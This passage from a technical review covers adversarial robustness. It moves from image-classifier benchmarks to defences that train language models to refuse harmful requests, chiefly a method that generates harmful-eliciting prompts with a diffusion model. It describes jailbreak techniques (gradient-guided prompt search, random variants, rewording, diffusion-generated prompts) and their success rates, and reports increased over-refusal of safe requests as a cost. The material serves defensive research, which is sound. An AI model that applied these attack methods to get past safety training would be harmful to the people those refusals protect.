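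Training against the larger set also gave clean accuracy 15 points lower than ℓ∞ training did, and accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks 20 points lower. The perceptually trained network still misclassified 90% of images under attacks from the set it was trained against.

The choice of norm affects robustness to other attacks even without a perceptual distance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) likewise reports that ℓ∞ training protects less well than ℓ2 training against a range of other attacks. Training on both norms together added little.

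### Shifted images and unseen attacks at scale

The largest comparison, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested 706 robust models by changing either the test images or the attack. The shifted images came from other datasets with the same classes or had corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression, and the study kept the attack used in training. It ran the unseen attacks on the ordinary test images. These attacks used a larger ε, a different norm, recolouring or spatial changes, and two others were perceptual attacks.

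| Training setting | Average fall in robust accuracy, shifted images | Average fall, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 points | 42 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 points | 22 points |

Clean accuracy falls on shifted images too, so the clean-adversarial gap need not grow. For three well-known CIFAR-10 networks, it did.

| Network | Gap, ordinary test images | Gap, shifted images | Robust accuracy, shifted images | Accuracy, unseen attacks |
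|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | 32.3 points | 34.9 points | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 29.8 points | 34.8 points | 36.7% | 31.1% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 22.5 points | 31.6 points | 44.4% | 35.8% |

Between the first and last of these networks, the gap narrowed by almost 10 points on ordinary test images but by only about 3 on shifted images. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained on images from a generator that had learned from CIFAR-10, so those images covered the original distribution more densely without adding much from outside it. The pattern fits the thin-coverage account, though the networks also differ in size and training method.

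Li and colleagues plotted models' robust accuracy on shifted images against their robust accuracy on ordinary test images, and for most kinds of shift the points followed a straight line. They extended the lines to predict that a model with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images would have a robust accuracy of only about 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. On ImageNet images with heavy fog, a 10-point gain in robust accuracy on ordinary images came with a gain of about 1 point.

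These ceilings are rough because they extrapolate beyond the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, which had 71% robust accuracy, and nobody knows whether the lines stay straight past that point. The low slopes are better supported than the ceilings, and they suggest that gains on standard leaderboards overstate progress on new kinds of image.

Robustness to one norm predicted robustness to other norms, larger limits and recolouring fairly well, but it barely predicted robustness to spatial changes or the stronger perceptual attack on CIFAR-10. The estimated ceiling of 52% under unseen attacks averages over these different cases, so it is a less reliable forecast than the ceilings for shifted images. Larger networks gained much more robustness to the training attack than to unseen ones.

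A few networks did far better than the trend. A network Pang and colleagues trained in 2020 ranked 70th for ordinary robust accuracy, at 53.8%, but third overall on the new tests because it kept 46.2% accuracy under unseen attacks. Its high score could reflect a real advantage or masked gradients, since the spatial, recolouring and perceptual attacks all rely on gradients. The comparison did not include an adaptive attack on this network.

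Resistance to ordinary image corruption is separate from adversarial robustness. Li and colleagues tested two leading methods from RobustBench's leaderboard for corrupted images. One had a robust accuracy of 1.0% on ordinary test images, although it classified 83.5% of shifted images correctly without an attack, compared with 76.0% for Wang, Pang and colleagues' network. Training on a wider variety of images therefore does not replace the inner maximisation.

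Architecture and pretraining can improve robustness to unseen attacks without changing the training attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaced the patch-cutting first layer of a vision transformer with a few convolutional layers. Together with changes to the training schedule, this increased robustness to unseen attacks more than it increased robustness to the ℓ∞ attack used in training.

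Evidence on which architecture is best is mixed. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tunes 40 pretrained networks on each of six small datasets against ℓ∞ attacks, then tests them on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and on corruptions. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, but adversarially pretrained networks did better when little computing power was available for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that vision transformers exceeded the robustness predicted from their ordinary scores by the most. The two findings do not contradict each other, because Li and colleagues measured robustness relative to that prediction and mostly studied networks trained for robustness from the start.

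### What changes for language models

An adversarially trained image classifier should give the same label when an image changes slightly, but a language model that refuses harmful requests should avoid harmful output however someone words the request, including in prompts that look nothing like the original. Whether the model behaves correctly depends on its output, and the prompts within a small distance ε of one prompt do not include all the others that matter.

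The inner maximisation also takes more computation for text. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an attacker cannot shift a token by 8/255 as they could a pixel value. Searching over replacement tokens takes many trials, which is too slow to repeat at every weight update. But the model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. A training program can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers and perturb them as it would pixels.

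Continuous adversarial training perturbs a model's token embeddings, and Hu and colleagues say it takes orders of magnitude less compute than training on attacks made of real tokens. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the activations inside the network. Most perturbed embeddings and activations don't correspond to any text a user could type, so both methods depend on robustness to these perturbations carrying over to real prompts.

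Robustness often extends to attacks not used in training. Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 100 harmful requests, using two attacks that were not part of its continuous adversarial training. The training cut the success rate of a gradient-guided search for harmful prompts from 39% to 4%, and that of an attack that tries many random variants of the request from 99% to zero.

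### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues argue that these methods still miss ordinary rewordings, such as a request put in the past tense or translated into another language. They call such prompts data-specific because they suit a harmful response in natural language generally, so they tend to work on many models. A string found by searching against one model is model-specific and transfers less well. Existing methods reduce the worst-case loss around a small collection of prompts but leave most of the natural distribution uncovered.

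Their remedy is distributional adversarial training, or DAT. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to Dong and colleagues' adversarial distributional training for images. DAT uses a diffusion language model, which fills in missing tokens anywhere in a text. An ordinary language model predicts a response from a prompt, whereas a diffusion model can start from the response and generate prompts that fit it. Training proceeds as follows:

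1. Take a set of harmful responses from an existing safety dataset.
2. For each kind of harmful behaviour, generate 1,000 candidate prompts with the diffusion model.
3. Test them on the model that is to be trained, and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers. This gives 1,600 prompts in all.
4. Perturb the embeddings of these prompts to make a harmful answer more likely, and update the weights to make a refusal more likely.

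The objective is to minimise

E_(y, x) [ max_δ A(x + δ, y) ] + λ · K

where y is a harmful response, x is a prompt that the diffusion model generated for it, and δ is a perturbation of the prompt's embeddings. The adversarial loss compares the harmful response with a refusal r:

A(x + δ, y) = log p_θ(y | x + δ) − log p_θ(r | x + δ)

If the model gives the harmful response a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.05, A is log 4, or about 1.4. If training changes these to 0.01 and 0.6, A falls to about −4.1. K is the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and the trained model on ordinary conversations. It discourages the trained model from refusing everything or losing its general abilities.

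Hu and colleagues put no effective limit on the size of δ. Only the number of attack steps limits it (20 steps for Llama3-8B and 40 for their other model). The training therefore has no perturbation set like those used for images, and a low loss doesn't guarantee robustness within a stated distance of each prompt.

### What the bound establishes

Hu and colleagues support the method with a bound. Let R be the robust risk on the true distribution of prompts that lead to harmful responses, and R′ the same risk when the diffusion model supplies the prompts. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

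|R − R′| ≤ 2Mt

Here t is the total variation distance between the distributions of true and generated prompts for a response, averaged over responses. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same set of prompts. For a fixed response, replacing one distribution with the other changes the average loss by at most 2M times their total variation distance. Averaging this bound over responses proves the result.

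With M = 5 and t = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1. With t = 0.9, the bound is 9, close to the largest possible difference of 10. Hu and colleagues do not measure t, and it could be large, because two distributions over long texts can have little overlap even when their samples look alike.

The bound also applies to all the prompts that the diffusion model would generate, whereas training uses the 1.6% that worked best on the target model. In a separate comparison at equal levels of compliance, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour resisted 78% of attacks with diffusion-generated prompts, compared with 39% for a model trained on the 16 least effective. Choosing the most effective prompts is a form of inner maximisation, so part of the benefit may come from harder examples and not from a closer match to natural language. Variety also helped, as the success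 rate of these attacks fell from 54% to 22% when the number of selected prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16.

### Results on two models

The main tests used Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Hu and colleagues ran diffusion-generated prompts, as well as the gradient-guided search, the random variants, automatic rewriting by another language model, and repeated sampling of the plain request. MixAT, the strongest earlier method, trains on both embedding perturbations and real-token attacks. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better except in the last column.

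| Model and training | Most successful of the four other attacks | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any attack | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
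| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Continuous | 14% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT | 5% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

When any successful attack counts, DAT reduced the success rate from MixAT's 77% to 36% on Llama3-8B, and from 75% to 18% on Qwen2.5-14B.

Both parts of the method were necessary. Training on diffusion-generated prompts without perturbing their embeddings protected Llama3-8B against similar prompts but left it open to random variants, which succeeded 88% of the time. Continuous training alone left it open to diffusion-generated prompts instead. Compared with training only on diffusion-generated prompts, combining the two raised the success rate of such prompts from 23% to 32% but removed the weakness to random variants. As with ℓ∞ changes and rotations on CIFAR-10, each kind of training mostly protected against its own kind of attack,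 and joint training recovered most of the protection against both.

Robustness again came with worse behavior on harmless inputs, mainly excessive refusal. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse safe requests that sound dangerous, compliance fell from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama3-8B and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Continuous training alone lowered compliance just as much on Llama3-8B, so the new prompts did not add to the loss there. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance was 8 points lower with DAT than with continuous training, but higher than with MixAT. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning questions hardly changed for Llama3-8B and fell by 1.6 to 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

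### Testing on the kind of prompt used in training

DAT's lead over MixAT comes almost entirely from one attack, which generates prompts by the same diffusion-based method as DAT's training data. DAT shows no advantage against the other four attacks. The published figures give only a range for the share of requests that at least one of these four broke, from the highest of their success rates to the sum of all four. On Llama3-8B, the range is 4–10% for MixAT and 8–18% for DAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, it is 5–7% for MixAT and 5–8% for DAT.

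The improvement is still real. The training and test requests came from different datasets, so the model had to do more than memorise particular prompts. The diffusion-generated prompts also transferred between models much better than the other attacks, and they succeeded at least 75% of the time against every earlier defence in the comparison. This shows a weakness shared across models, which DAT greatly reduces.

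Much less evidence supports the broader claim that DAT covers natural language well enough to handle rewordings in general. The experiments on the number and quality of training prompts also measured success with diffusion-generated prompts. Hu and colleagues did not test requests in the past tense or in other languages, although failures on such requests motivated the method.
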